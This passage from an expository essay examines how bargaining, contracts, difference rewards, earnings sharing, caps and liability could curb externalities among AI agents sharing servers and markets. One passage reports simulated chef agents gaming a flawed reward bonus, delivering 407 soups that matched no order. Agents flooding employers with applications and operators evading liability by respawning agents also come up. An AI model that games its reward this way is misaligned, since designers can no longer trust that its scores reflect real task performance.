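A single resident can also be a holdout, someone whose consent a deal needs and who demands an enormous price for it. Krier suggests that when a developer wants to build in a residential area, the homeowners form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at a common price. He says that homeowners then do best to answer honestly, because padding their figure can prevent the deal but won't raise their payment.

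The owner whose figure sets the price still has a reason to exaggerate. If three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30, the lowest equal price that satisfies all of them is 30 each. The third owner could claim 38 instead, and if the developer is willing to pay 114 in total, everyone gets 38. The club does help, because it replaces three negotiations with one.

Krier would also make people who habitually name extreme prices pay a regular fee, set as a percentage of the price they claim. At 1 per cent, claiming $10 million would cost $100,000 a year. This would discourage bluffing, but it would also charge people who really do care a lot about their street.

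His last remedy is to make any group that blocks a project compensate everyone the veto harms, such as tenants who face higher rents. Someone would have to estimate those losses, just as a Pigouvian charge requires an estimate of damages. The remedy also changes who holds the rights, because residents who must pay to refuse a project no longer fully own the right to refuse it.

Krier thinks bargaining would still depend on the state. Courts would have to enforce contracts when a trucking company refuses to pay, and citizens would have to decide democratically whether they start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. He warns that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash. He leaves out catastrophic risks, since nobody can usefully negotiate with a person who intends to release a pathogen.

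### Cheaper deals and cheaper nuisances

Shahidi and colleagues start from the similar idea that AI agents could very cheaply learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that people keep them. People often cut negotiations short because their time is scarce. An agent can run many negotiations at once and for longer, and it could start bargaining over a summer rental a year and a half ahead.

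But the low transaction costs that help agents make deals also make it easy for them to bother others. Shahidi and colleagues therefore warn about floods of job applications and don't expect markets full of agents to be automatically efficient. They leave the overall effect on welfare open. A reader of Krier's essay raised a related objection, that some transaction costs are useful because bearing them shows that a person is serious. An applicant who spends an evening on a cover letter probably wants the job, but if an agent writes a thousand letters in that time, the employer learns much less from each one.

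Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to bring back some of the cost, for instance by charging people for each post. In Coase's terms, one could say that the employer owns its attention and sells some of it, perhaps by asking for a $5 deposit that it returns to anyone it interviews. Shahidi and colleagues say that a similar charge, which lets websites bill AI crawlers for access, follows Pigou's logic. Both descriptions seem fair, because the two remedies are nearly the same when the injured party sets a price that everyone else can take or leave.

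Who holds the right matters more here than with two fixed agents. If applicants had a right to send as many letters as they liked, an employer could try paying them to stop. But operators would then create more agents to collect the money, as they would with a fixed refund per agent. Giving the employer the right to refuse unpaid mail avoids this. So where anyone can cheaply create another agent, it is safer to give the right to the party that receives the requests.

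### Binding contracts between learning agents

Computer scientists have tested the Coasean idea on simulated agents. They mostly use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error from rewards in a shared environment. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) let such agents sign contracts that automatically transfer reward between them depending on what they do. One agent proposes a contract, and it takes effect only if all the others accept. The agents can still act as they like afterwards.

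One example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player social dilemma in which each player can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets −1, and if both defect, each gets −2. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect.

Now suppose they sign a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5. A lone defector then gets −1.5 instead of 0, and the player who cooperated also gets −1.5. Cooperating is better whatever the other player does (−1 against −1.5 if the other cooperates, and −1.5 against −2 if the other defects). Both would sign, because each gets −1 with the contract instead of −2 without it.

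Christoffersen and colleagues prove more generally that if one agent can propose any contract, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible welfare. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent relies on a threat that it wouldn't carry out.

In the queue, B will reject any contract that leaves it with less than the 16 it can get without one. A, the proposer, can keep whatever the two earn beyond 16, so it does best when the total is as large as possible. It proposes that each send 3 requests, with a heavy fine for sending more, and that B pay A a signing fee of 2. A ends up with 20 and B with 16. B is no better off than it would be without a contract, and in the general proof the same is true of every agent except the proposer. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unfair, and that limiting the transfers to make it fairer may reduce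 welfare.

The theorem requires strong assumptions. Everyone must be able to see the state of the world and who did what, so that the right agent is fined. The proof sets the fine as high as the most the offender could earn in the whole game and assumes the offender can't avoid paying, but a real operator might close its account or go bankrupt. Only one agent may propose contracts. If two can, welfare may fall short of the optimum, because an agent can use an early contract to improve what it would get by rejecting the other's later offer.

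The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents. In a game called Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents neglect it. With contracts, they could agree to pay an agent for each piece of waste it removed, with the other agents splitting the cost. In Emergency Merge, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars and loses 100 for every step of delay, while each car loses only 1. The ambulance could pay the cars to let it through, much as Coase's farmer pays for a smaller herd.

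Contracts brought the agents to the best joint outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma at all three group sizes. Agents that could only make voluntary gifts did much worse. A promised gift is not binding, so an agent that already has what it wanted has no reason to give it.

Ordinary training went badly in the larger Cleanup games, with four and eight agents, probably because the proposers settled on poor contracts before the others had learned how to respond to good ones. Christoffersen and colleagues then trained the agents under random contracts before letting them learn which contracts to propose and accept. In almost all the complex games, these agents did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximize everyone's reward. The exception was an apple-gathering game with two agents, which had so much space that they hardly got in each other's way and did best when left alone.

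These are impressive results for selfish agents, but the researchers had already done part of the bargaining. They designed the contracts for each game by hand and left the agents a single number to settle. In Cleanup, the agents negotiated the price of removing waste, but they didn't have to discover that they should pay for its removal.

In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a principal offers the contracts, paying agents to act as it wants. The paper reports that this can maximize welfare in simulated social dilemmas with little interference in the agents' own rewards. It also adds small extra payments, because an agent that has learned its payoffs imperfectly may deviate when a contract makes good behaviour barely worthwhile. For the same reason, the penalty in the queue should be comfortably above 2.25.

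### Bargaining while still learning

A newly deployed agent may not know what its own requests are worth, whereas Coase's farmer knows exactly what each steer will destroy. In *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024) examine whether the Coase theorem holds when both sides are still learning their payoffs. In their model, an upstream player repeatedly picks one of several actions, and its choice affects a downstream player, as a factory's waste affects a fishery downriver. Neither knows the average payoff of any action, and each must learn from noisy results.

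Without property rights, the players can't pay each other, and the upstream player gradually learns which action is best for itself. If that action isn't also best for the pair, the total welfare loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, however well both players learn.

Payments change this because the downstream player can offer the upstream player money to take a particular action. The smallest payment that will work is the amount the upstream player gives up by taking that action. Scheid and colleagues designed a procedure to find this amount by trial and error. Suppose A, the upstream player, gains 2.6 by running a heavy backup job at noon instead of midnight, and the noon job costs B, the downstream player, 8. B doesn't know how much A gains, so it offers 4 a day for several weeks and sees that A mostly switches to midnight. When B lowers the offer to 2, A mostly stays at noon.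 B tries 3, then 2.5, and keeps narrowing the range until it can offer slightly more than 2.6. Each step takes weeks because A is also learning and sometimes experiments.

Once B knows how much it must pay A to take each action, it can use an ordinary learning algorithm to work out which action is worth paying for. Scheid and colleagues prove that the average welfare loss then shrinks towards zero, so the theorem still holds.

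The average loss may shrink slowly, though. When both sides use a standard algorithm, the guaranteed limit on the loss falls roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving that limit takes about sixteen times as many rounds. In the paper's simulation, two firms with ten possible actions moved towards the best joint outcome over five million rounds, which would take about two months at one round per second. That many rounds might be feasible for software agents but not for a farmer and a cattle-raiser.

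The proof also assumes that A judges each offer on its own. If A realized what B was doing, it could turn down 4 for a few weeks in the hope of getting 6. The assumptions rule this out by requiring A's losses from refusing worthwhile offers to stay small. The model covers only two players, and Scheid and colleagues leave larger groups for later work.

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) extends the result to situations where today's action changes tomorrow's choices. This is common on servers, where a burst of requests can leave a backlog for everyone who comes later. The payment must then cover everything the agent gives up in the long run, and the right amount depends on the current state, such as the length of the backlog. The paying side first searches for the right payment in each state, then uses those payments to steer the agent. Helou proves that the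 average welfare loss again shrinks towards zero.

His simulation tests something simpler. An agent travelling towards a goal can go fast and pollute heavily, go slowly and pollute less, or take a detour that reduces the pollution. Without a subsidy, it mostly goes fast. When the detour earns a fixed subsidy, regardless of how much pollution has built up, the agent learns to take it more often, average welfare rises and pollution falls. This suggests that crude payments can help, but it doesn't show how well the full search procedure would work.

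The theorem also requires the agent to visit every state often enough for the paying side to learn the right payment there. This is reasonable for a normal busy afternoon, but nobody wants a server to be close to collapse often, and the right payment in that state could be many times higher than usual.

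## Build other agents' losses into the agent's own reward

A contract changes what an agent gains from selfish behaviour but leaves the agent as selfish as before. The agent's builder can instead write other agents' losses directly into its goal. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer worked on this at NASA's Ames Research Center in the late 1990s, with systems such as routers, satellites and planetary rovers in mind, which are often too large for a central controller to run in detail. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they therefore asked what reward each part should pursue, selfishly and by trial and error, for the whole system to do well.

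A private reward gives each agent only its own earnings, which leads to social dilemmas. A shared reward gives every agent the welfare of the whole group, so no agent can gain by harming the group. In a large group, however, a shared reward gives an agent little indication of whether its own actions helped.

### The difference reward

Wolpert and Tumer's solution was to reward each agent for the difference it makes:

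*D_i* = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z* without *i*).

Here *z* is the record of what every agent did, and *G* is the resulting welfare. To find the second term, the designer deletes agent *i*'s actions from the record, leaves everyone else's unchanged, and recalculates welfare. Wolpert and Tumer called this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never been born. Unlike the film, the calculation doesn't predict how the other agents would have acted without agent *i*. If A left the shared queue, B would send more requests, but the formula leaves this out and so needs no model of B.

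Wolpert and Tumer wanted a reward to have two properties. One is that an agent's action should raise its reward exactly when it raises welfare. The difference reward has this property because *G*(*z* without *i*) doesn't depend on agent *i*'s actions, so *D_i* and *G* change by the same amount when only agent *i* changes what it does. The best joint outcome is therefore always a Nash equilibrium, although there may be worse equilibria that the agents can leave only if several of them change their actions at once.

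The other property is that an agent should be able to detect its own effect on the reward despite variation in what everyone else does. Suppose twenty agents share ten servers, two to each. Agent A cuts its requests from 4 to 3 while agent B, on the same server, keeps sending 4, so their joint earnings rise from 32 to 35. If the other nine servers earn 20 less that minute, a shared reward falls by 17, and A wrongly learns that its cut did harm. A's difference reward still rises from 0 to 3, because the other nine servers earn the same with or without A and so cancel out.

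Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, compared all three rewards in a simulation. Each week, 168 agents each chose one night to visit a bar. A night with *x* guests was worth *x*e^(−*x*/6) in total, which is highest with six guests, so both empty and crowded nights were bad. The private reward was an equal share of the night's value. By week 2,000 of a typical run, the results were:

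| Reward | Average value of a week |
|---|---|
| Private | 3.25 |
| Shared | 6.01 |
| Difference | 13.05 |

With the private reward, the agents spread evenly over the week and every night was overcrowded. The shared reward eventually led to the best arrangement, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than thirty times as long as the difference reward.

In the best arrangement, six agents go on each of six nights, and the other 132 all go on the seventh, which is worth practically nothing. If one of the 132 moved to a good night, that night's value would fall from 2.21 to 2.18, so the agent gets a higher difference reward by staying. This arrangement is fine if one designer owns all 168 agents, but 132 separate owners would probably object.

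### The reward in the shared queue

With two agents in the shared queue, welfare is (*x₁* + *x₂*)(12 − *x₁* − *x₂*). Without A it would be *x₂*(12 − *x₂*). Subtracting one from the other gives A's difference reward:

*D₁* = *x₁*(12 − *x₁* − *x₂*) − *x₁x₂*.

The first part is what A earns for its operator, and *x₁x₂* is the delay it imposes on B. Each of A's *x₁* requests takes 1 off each of B's *x₂* answers. The slope with respect to *x₁* is 12 − 2*x₁* − 2*x₂*, which is zero when the total is 6. If B sends 4 requests, A's difference reward is 3 for one request, 4 for two and 3 for three, so A sends two.

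The same calculation works for any number of agents. Agent *i* imposes a delay of *x_i*(*X* − *x_i*) on the others, the slope becomes 12 − 2*X*, and the best total is again 6. The designer can also account for harm to people who have no agent in the queue by subtracting it from *G*.

But the difference reward doesn't determine how the agents divide the 6 requests, because any split that adds up to 6 is an equilibrium. If A sends 5 and B sends 1, A's operator earns 30 and B's earns 6, yet neither agent can raise its difference reward by changing its own number. Under the flat fee of 3, B's best reply to A's 5 requests is 2, A's best reply to B's 1 is 4, and further replies bring both towards 3. Both agents pay the same fee per request, whereas the difference reward deducts 5 for each of B's requests and only 1 for each of A's.

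Agents can also fail to settle if they revise their choices at the same moment. If both are sending 4, each cuts to 2. Each then sees room for 4 and goes back up, and they can repeat this forever. If they move only halfway towards their best reply each time, both reach 3 in one step.

### Routers and Braess' paradox

Wolpert and Tumer also tested the idea on data networks, where routers pass packets of data towards their destinations. Each router commonly uses the path that is fastest for its own packets, without counting the delay this causes other packets. This can lead to Braess' paradox, in which adding a link to a network slows everyone down.

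Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, use roads as an example. Two routes connect two towns, each with a narrow stretch and a wide stretch. When *x* cars use a stretch, a narrow one delays each driver by 10*x* units of time and a wide one by 50 + *x*. Six drivers split evenly, three to a route, so each is delayed by 30 + 53 = 83 units.

Someone then builds a shortcut that costs 10 + *x* and lets drivers use both narrow stretches and avoid the wide ones. The first driver to take it has a total cost of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which is 2 less than before. But the cost rises by 10 for each of the three drivers already on the second narrow stretch and falls by only 1 for each of the two still on the wide stretch the first driver left, so the other drivers' combined cost rises by 28. More drivers switch until two are on each of the three possible routes,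 and everyone's cost is 92.

A driver with a difference reward would not have made the first switch to the shortcut. That switch raises the total cost by 26, which lowers the driver's difference reward by 26, so the shortcut stays empty.

The simulations used four kinds of network with between five and eighteen routers, and Wolpert and Tumer averaged the results over twenty runs. They compared learning routers that used an approximate difference reward with an idealized version of shortest-path routing that always knew the current load everywhere. In the network with the same layout and costs as the roads, the average cost per packet was:

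| Traffic level | Shortest path, no shortcut | Shortest path, with shortcut | Difference reward, no shortcut | Difference reward, with shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 |
| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 61.10 | 51.69 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 |
| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |

The shortcut helps both shortest-path routing and the learning routers in light traffic. In heavy traffic, it makes shortest-path routing much worse, while the learning routers mostly avoid the paradox, though not quite at the highest traffic level.

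Wolpert and Tumer report that shortest-path routing cost up to 32 per cent more. This matches a case in another network where it cost 10.40 per packet against 7.88, but the same set of results includes 8.35 against 5.93, which is 41 per cent more. The 32 per cent figure had already appeared in *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, by Tumer and Wolpert (1999).

The learning routers had some help, however. Their learning method was very crude, so Wolpert and Tumer sometimes let a version with full knowledge of the network's loads choose for them. The main results used the halfway setting for this help. Without it, the routers did about as well as shortest-path routing in the road-like network and worse in a larger one. Wolpert and Tumer had also picked networks in which shortest-path routing suffers from the paradox. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the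 difference reward favors the right choices, but weaker evidence that routers can learn to make those choices on their own.

### Counterfactual baselines in deep learning

To calculate a difference reward, the designer needs a formula for welfare or a simulator that can replay events without the agent. The bar example had a formula, but most interesting environments don't. Any measure of an agent's effect also needs a counterfactual baseline, an alternative course of events to compare with, and it is often unclear what the agent should be doing in it.

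Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) used neural networks to deal with both problems in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*. Their method, COMA, trains a "critic" that uses information about the whole game to estimate the team's future reward from any combination of actions. Holding the other agents' actions fixed, COMA compares the estimate for the action an agent took with the average estimate for all the actions it could have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each one. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as computing the difference reward from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment.

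In the shared queue, suppose B sends 4 requests and A is equally likely to send 2, 3 or 4. Welfare would be 36, 35 or 32 respectively, averaging 34⅓. A therefore gets a credit of 1⅔ for sending two, ⅔ for sending three and −2⅓ for sending four. After training, the agents no longer need the critic and act on what they can observe.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each fighting unit. Every agent could see only its surroundings, and all received the same reward. The percentages of battles won were:

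| Units on each side | Agents learning separately (best version) | Shared critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Simple hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The fairest test of the counterfactual baseline is a comparison with the ordinary baseline, which shows a gain of 4 to 10 percentage points. Most of the improvement over separate learning seems to come from the shared critic. In the battle with mixed units, a simple rule (run into range and all attack the same enemy) still beat every learning method.

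This work is nearly a decade old. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) lists many later methods, including VDN and QMIX, which estimate the team's prospects by combining separate estimates for each agent. These methods address the same difficulty, which can otherwise produce "lazy agents" that do little while their teammates earn the shared reward. The counterfactual baseline is still widely used, according to *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a variant that averages over what teammates usually do instead of using what they actually did.

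Language models can now write the rewards. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol to repair reward programs for cooperative games. In one game, two simulated chefs stand on opposite sides of a counter, and the one who can reach the ingredients has to pass them to the other, who cooks. The chefs earn points for delivering soup and smaller bonuses for useful steps along the way.

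The chefs scored 65.6 on average when they shared the bonuses equally, but only 0.4 when each bonus went to the chef who performed the step, even though the team's bonus for each step was the same. A chef who gets no credit for passing ingredients across the counter has no reason to keep doing it. The externality here is an unrewarded benefit, the opposite of the one in the shared queue.

The chefs also exploited a mistake in the game's standard reward, which gave a bonus for picking up any cooked soup, whether or not it matched an order. Over 150 test episodes they delivered 407 soups, none of which matched an order. GPT-6.1 Sol used measurements of which actions the reward favoured to produce a reward that scored 87.2, the best result. Its lead over 65.6 could be chance, because there were only five training runs.

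### When the operators are rivals

In all of these experiments, a single designer sets every agent's reward. Wolpert and Tumer saw this as a great advantage over economic regulation. A regulator has to add incentives on top of whatever people already want, but the designer of a team controls the agents' entire "psychology". The designer also doesn't need auctions or other devices that get people to reveal their preferences honestly.

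A company that runs a thousand agents on its own servers is in this position and could use difference rewards now, but operators who compete with one another are not. Du and colleagues compare the two situations to a football team before and after someone offers each player a bonus for scoring. Before the bonus, a player can trust a teammate to pass whenever a pass is more likely to lead to a goal, but afterwards the teammate may prefer to shoot.

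The shared queue shows how much an operator could lose by volunteering. Suppose A maximizes its difference reward while B still maximizes its own earnings. A cuts back to keep the total at 6, B takes the space A gave up, and A cuts back again. They settle only when A sends nothing and B sends 6.

| A's goal | B's goal | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | Own earnings | 16 | 16 |
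| Difference reward | Own earnings | 0 | 36 |
| Own earnings | Difference reward | 36 | 0 |
| Difference reward | Difference reward | 18 | 18 (if they split equally) |

Welfare is 36 once one agent adopts the difference reward, but that agent's operator gets none of it. Each operator does better by keeping its agent selfish, whatever the other operator does, so the operators face their own social dilemma when they choose their agents' goals. A developer who trained the difference reward into a model would face the same problem, because operators could buy a different model.

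The platform could instead leave the agents' goals alone and charge for the same quantity. If it bills A's operator *x₁x₂* for the delay to B, A's earnings after the bill equal its difference reward, so a purely selfish agent behaves as the designer wants. Wolpert and Tumer describe tolls as a special case of giving agents new goals. When both agents send 3, each operator pays 9, as with the flat fee, and needs the same fixed refund.

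To set a bill like this, the platform only needs to know how much delay each agent is causing now, whereas a flat fee requires it to work out the best total in advance. But the bill favours whoever arrives first. An operator already sending 5 requests pays 1 for each, while a newcomer that sends one pays 5 for it.

Operators also have a reason to lie once money is involved. If B claims that delays cost it twice as much as they do, A's bill goes up, A sends fewer requests, and B gets a shorter queue. A designer who wrote B's goal could look up the true cost.

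### Exchanging shares of the earnings

Operators could also give one another a stake in their agents' success. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) asked how large this stake must be. In their simplest scheme, every agent keeps a fraction *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. They looked for the largest *s* at which cooperating is still each agent's best choice, whatever the others do.

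In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can either defect and earn 1 or cooperate and give the other player 3. An agent that keeps a fraction *s* of its reward and hands the rest to the other player gains *s* by defecting, but loses 3(1 − *s*), its share of the 3 the other player would have received. The two are equal when *s* = 3/4, so both players will cooperate if each hands over slightly more than a quarter of its reward.

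With three players, cooperation gives 1.5 to each of the other two, and the most a player can keep falls to 3/5. As the group grows, the result depends on who affects whom:

| Players | Most each can keep if all affect all equally | Most each can keep if each affects one other |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 10 | 25% | 75% |
| 100 | 3% | 75% |

In the last column, each player gives a quarter of its reward to the one player whose choice affects it, so the size of the group doesn't matter. Willis and colleagues also tried a ring of players in which influence halves with each step of distance. In that ring, the fraction of its reward each player can keep never falls below 3/7 (about 43 per cent), because it needs to share only with its nearest neighbours. A shared server is more like the middle column, since every request delays everyone.

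The queue is also harder than these games because agents can send any number of requests, including fractions on average. If A and B could send only 3 or 4, each could keep 60 per cent of its earnings and both would choose 3. Without that limit, they must share their earnings equally to reach the best total of exactly 6. At that total, a tiny increase in A's requests gains A as much as it costs B, so A will hold back only if it cares about both amounts equally. If each keeps 75 per cent, they send 3.6 each and welfare is 34.6, still better than the 32 they get without sharing. With five agents, each can keep only a fifth of its earnings to reach the best total.

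Equal sharing solves the problem of how to split the requests. If A sends 5 and B sends 1, each still gets 18, so both operators have a reason to sign. Unlike a contract with fines, the agreement doesn't require them to list forbidden actions, and they decide only once whether to sign. Willis and colleagues note that it may not be rational for independent agents to adopt rewards added by a designer, and that such schemes often don't specify where the extra reward comes from. Sharing earnings needs no extra reward because it only redistributes what the agents already earn.

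The scheme requires binding agreements and a currency that all parties value equally. Someone must also be able to check what each operator earned, which is much harder than counting its requests. Each operator also gains less from improving its own agent as more of that agent's earnings go to others. With a hundred operators in the queue, each would keep 1 per cent of what its agent earns but would presumably still pay the full cost of running it.

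Players may refuse to sign even a good agreement. Willis and colleagues give the example of Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way. A player who expects the other to give way anyway has no reason to hand over part of its winnings. Finding the smallest transfers is also slow when there is no simple pattern to who affects whom. Their program took 86 seconds for 17 players, and the time roughly tripled with each additional player.

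They also warn that cooperation can hurt people outside the group, as when firms collude. If two operators in the queue also sell competing products, a stake in each other's earnings gives them less reason to undercut each other's prices.

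## Use caps and liability instead of prices

Fees, contracts and difference rewards work by changing what an agent gains from a request, so they have no effect if the agent doesn't respond to that change. A cap works even then, because the owner of the shared queue can accept six requests and refuse the seventh.

Prices also work badly for some harms. Nobody can set a sensible fee for deleting a stranger's database by mistake, because nobody knows in advance whose database it will be or what it will hold. The law can instead make the operator pay for the damage after it happens. Supporters of caps and liability therefore think that pricing each action is the wrong way to deal with two serious problems, overload and accidents.

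### When a cap errs less than a fee

With perfect knowledge, a fee and a cap work equally well. In the five-agent queue, a fee of 4.8 and a cap of 6 both bring the total to 6 requests. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman asked which works better when a regulator has to choose in advance with imperfect information. A fee fixes the cost of one more request but leaves the number of requests uncertain, whereas a cap fixes the number.

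Suppose an answer with no delay is worth 9 on quiet days and 15 on busy days, instead of always 12, and the owner has to set one rule for both. The best total is then 4.5 requests on quiet days and 7.5 on busy days. A cap of 6 is off by 1.5 on both kinds of day. Under the fee of 4.8, the agents send 3.5 requests on quiet days and 8.5 on busy days, so the fee is off by 1 on both and does slightly better than the cap.

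Now suppose the server crashes when it gets more than 7 requests, making every answer worthless, and the agents can't tell when they're about to reach that limit. With the same fee, the server crashes every busy day.

| Rule | Welfare on quiet days | Welfare on busy days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 6 | 18 | 54 | 36 |
| Fee of 4.8, server never crashes | 19.25 | 55.25 | 37.25 |
| Fee of 4.8, server crashes above 7 | 19.25 | 0 | 9.6 |
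| Fee of 6.6, server crashes above 7 | 14 | 56 | 35 |
| Fee of 4.8 and a cap of 7 | 19.25 | 56 | 37.6 |

The owner can prevent the crash by raising the fee to 6.6, but this drives away too many requests on quiet days. The cap of 6 does better, and charging 4.8 while refusing anything beyond 7 requests does better still.

Weitzman's condition compares two slopes. As the total grows, one more request becomes less valuable to its operator and more damaging to everyone else. A fee does better if the value falls faster than the damage rises, and a cap does better if the damage rises faster. Let *s* be the slope at which the value falls, *d* the slope at which the damage rises, and *σ*² the variance of the regulator's error about the value. Applied to requests, Weitzman's formula is

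advantage of the fee = *σ*²(*s* − *d*)/(2*s*²).

In the queue, each of the five agents sends a fifth of the total *X*. One more request is therefore worth 12 − 1.2*X* to its operator and does 0.8*X* of damage to the others, so *s* is 1.2 and *d* is 0.8. The value is always 3 too high or too low, so *σ*² is 9. The formula gives 1.25, the difference between 37.25 and 36 in the table.

A server that collapses at capacity is the clearest case for a cap, because *d* is enormous near the limit. The opposite case is a steady nuisance, such as spam that takes each recipient the same few seconds to delete whether it is the first message of the day or the fiftieth. In that case *d* is zero and the right fee is the cost of those seconds, which the regulator can set without knowing what the messages are worth to their senders.

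Each extra ton of greenhouse gas emitted in a year does nearly the same damage, because one year's emissions add only a little to what is already in the air. Newell and Pizer estimate in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that a price on these gases would bring several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit. Low-quality text that slowly builds up on the web may be similar.

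Two of Weitzman's refinements matter for agents. A cap becomes more attractive relative to a fee if requests do the most damage just when operators want them most, as on the morning of a big sale, when human shoppers need the server too. A fee becomes more attractive when there are many users whose needs vary independently, because unexpected changes in their demand partly cancel out and the fee holds back the users who gain least. This benefit disappears if their needs all move together, because they then behave like a single user. Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* that copies of one agent may make the same mistakes at the same time. If thousands of copies overestimate the value of a request together, a fee will not hold them back.

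The comparison between caps and prices assumes that the regulator can't change its rule for a while. Weitzman says the comparison becomes irrelevant if a regulator can adjust its rule continually and everyone responds at once. A platform comes much closer to this than a government does. The case for a cap is therefore strongest for harm that builds up within seconds, like a burst of retries, because even a platform may not adjust a price in time.

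### Sharing out the places

An owner who sets a cap still has to decide who gets in, and defenders of Pigouvian charges see this as the main weakness of caps. For the five operators whose requests were worth 14, 12, 10, 8 and 6 before delay, a fee of 3 raised welfare from 25 to 28. If the owner gives out four places by lottery, average welfare is 24, below the 25 with no limit. The lottery shortens the queue, but it is as likely to shut out the request worth 14 as the one worth 6.

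Trading can fix this. If the operator with the most valuable request loses the lottery, it can buy a place from the operator with the least valuable one. In a queue of four, these requests earn 10 and 2, so a trade at any price between 2 and 10 leaves both operators better off and brings welfare back to 28.

Governments already use tradable allowances to limit pollution. Each year they issue a fixed number, let firms trade them, and heavily penalize any firm that pollutes more than its allowances permit. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a similar system for the computation that companies use to run AI models, mainly to reduce emissions and help smaller firms compete.

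A government can auction the allowances or give them away. "Grandfathering" gives each firm a fraction of what it used in the past, while "benchmarking" gives it roughly what an efficient firm would need for the same output. Grandfathering would be risky with agents because an operator that expected it could send thousands of useless requests to get a bigger allowance later.

Trading also causes problems when the same request does more harm in one place or at one time than another. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. For example, agents that bought unused midnight allowances and used them at noon could crash a server without exceeding the daily cap.

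*Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes auctioning scarce resources such as computing power and priority slots. Every user would start with the same amount of a special currency for their agents to bid with. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered such an auction fair if nobody preferred another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

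Equal budgets should make bids a better guide to need. In *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, Weitzman found that prices do better relative to rationing at getting a scarce good to those who need it most when needs vary widely or incomes are fairly equal. The start-up that had only 20 to spend on a request worth 100 to it could win an auction against the large firm if both had the same amount of currency.

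But Tomašev and colleagues admit that a more capable agent may get more out of the same budget. People without an agent also have nobody to bid for them. Equal budgets, like fixed refunds, give operators a reason to invent users, so the researchers suggest that people prove they are unique humans before they receive some kinds of allocation.

### Paying after the harm

Under liability, a regulator does not have to forecast damage. After an agent harms someone, a court works out the cost and orders the operator to pay. An operator that expects this will weigh the risk itself, and it usually knows more than a regulator about what its agent does and how to make it safer.

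Under strict liability, the operator pays whenever its agent causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Both rules work less well when the operator is poor. As Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), someone with $30,000 who might cause a $100,000 accident will treat it as causing only $30,000 of harm, because that is all they can lose.

Suppose an operator with $30,000 runs an agent that has a 10 per cent chance of doing $100,000 of harm this year. Extra testing would reduce the chance to 2 per cent and take $2,700 worth of effort. The testing would prevent $8,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But under strict liability, the operator's own expected loss would fall by only 8 per cent of $30,000, or $2,400, so the operator would skip the testing.

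Negligence gives the operator a stronger reason to be careful. If the testing counts as proper care, it frees the operator from all liability and saves it 10 per cent of its $30,000 in assets, or $3,000, which is enough to justify the testing. With assets of $20,000, the saving would be only $2,000, and the operator would skip the testing under either rule.

Under a negligence rule, an operator that takes proper care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it may run too many agents even if it runs each one carefully.

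The problem of injurers who can't pay is unusually severe with AI agents. An agent normally owns nothing that a court could seize, and copying one costs very little. An operator with $1 million could make a hundred copies and put each in its own company with $10,000. The victim of a $100,000 accident would then recover at most $10,000 from the company responsible, unless a court held the operator liable.

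Some operators may never face a claim. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who can't pay from "disappearing defendants", whom nobody catches. An operator that deletes a harmful agent and starts another under a new name may be both. If victims can trace only one harmful agent in three, even a rich operator expects to pay for only a third of the damage.

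### Finding someone who can pay

The simplest remedy is to make the person or firm behind the agent liable. Shavell says such a rule works to the extent that the party held liable has money at stake and can control the injurer. Hadfield and Koh consider requiring every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or organization that is responsible for everything the agent does.

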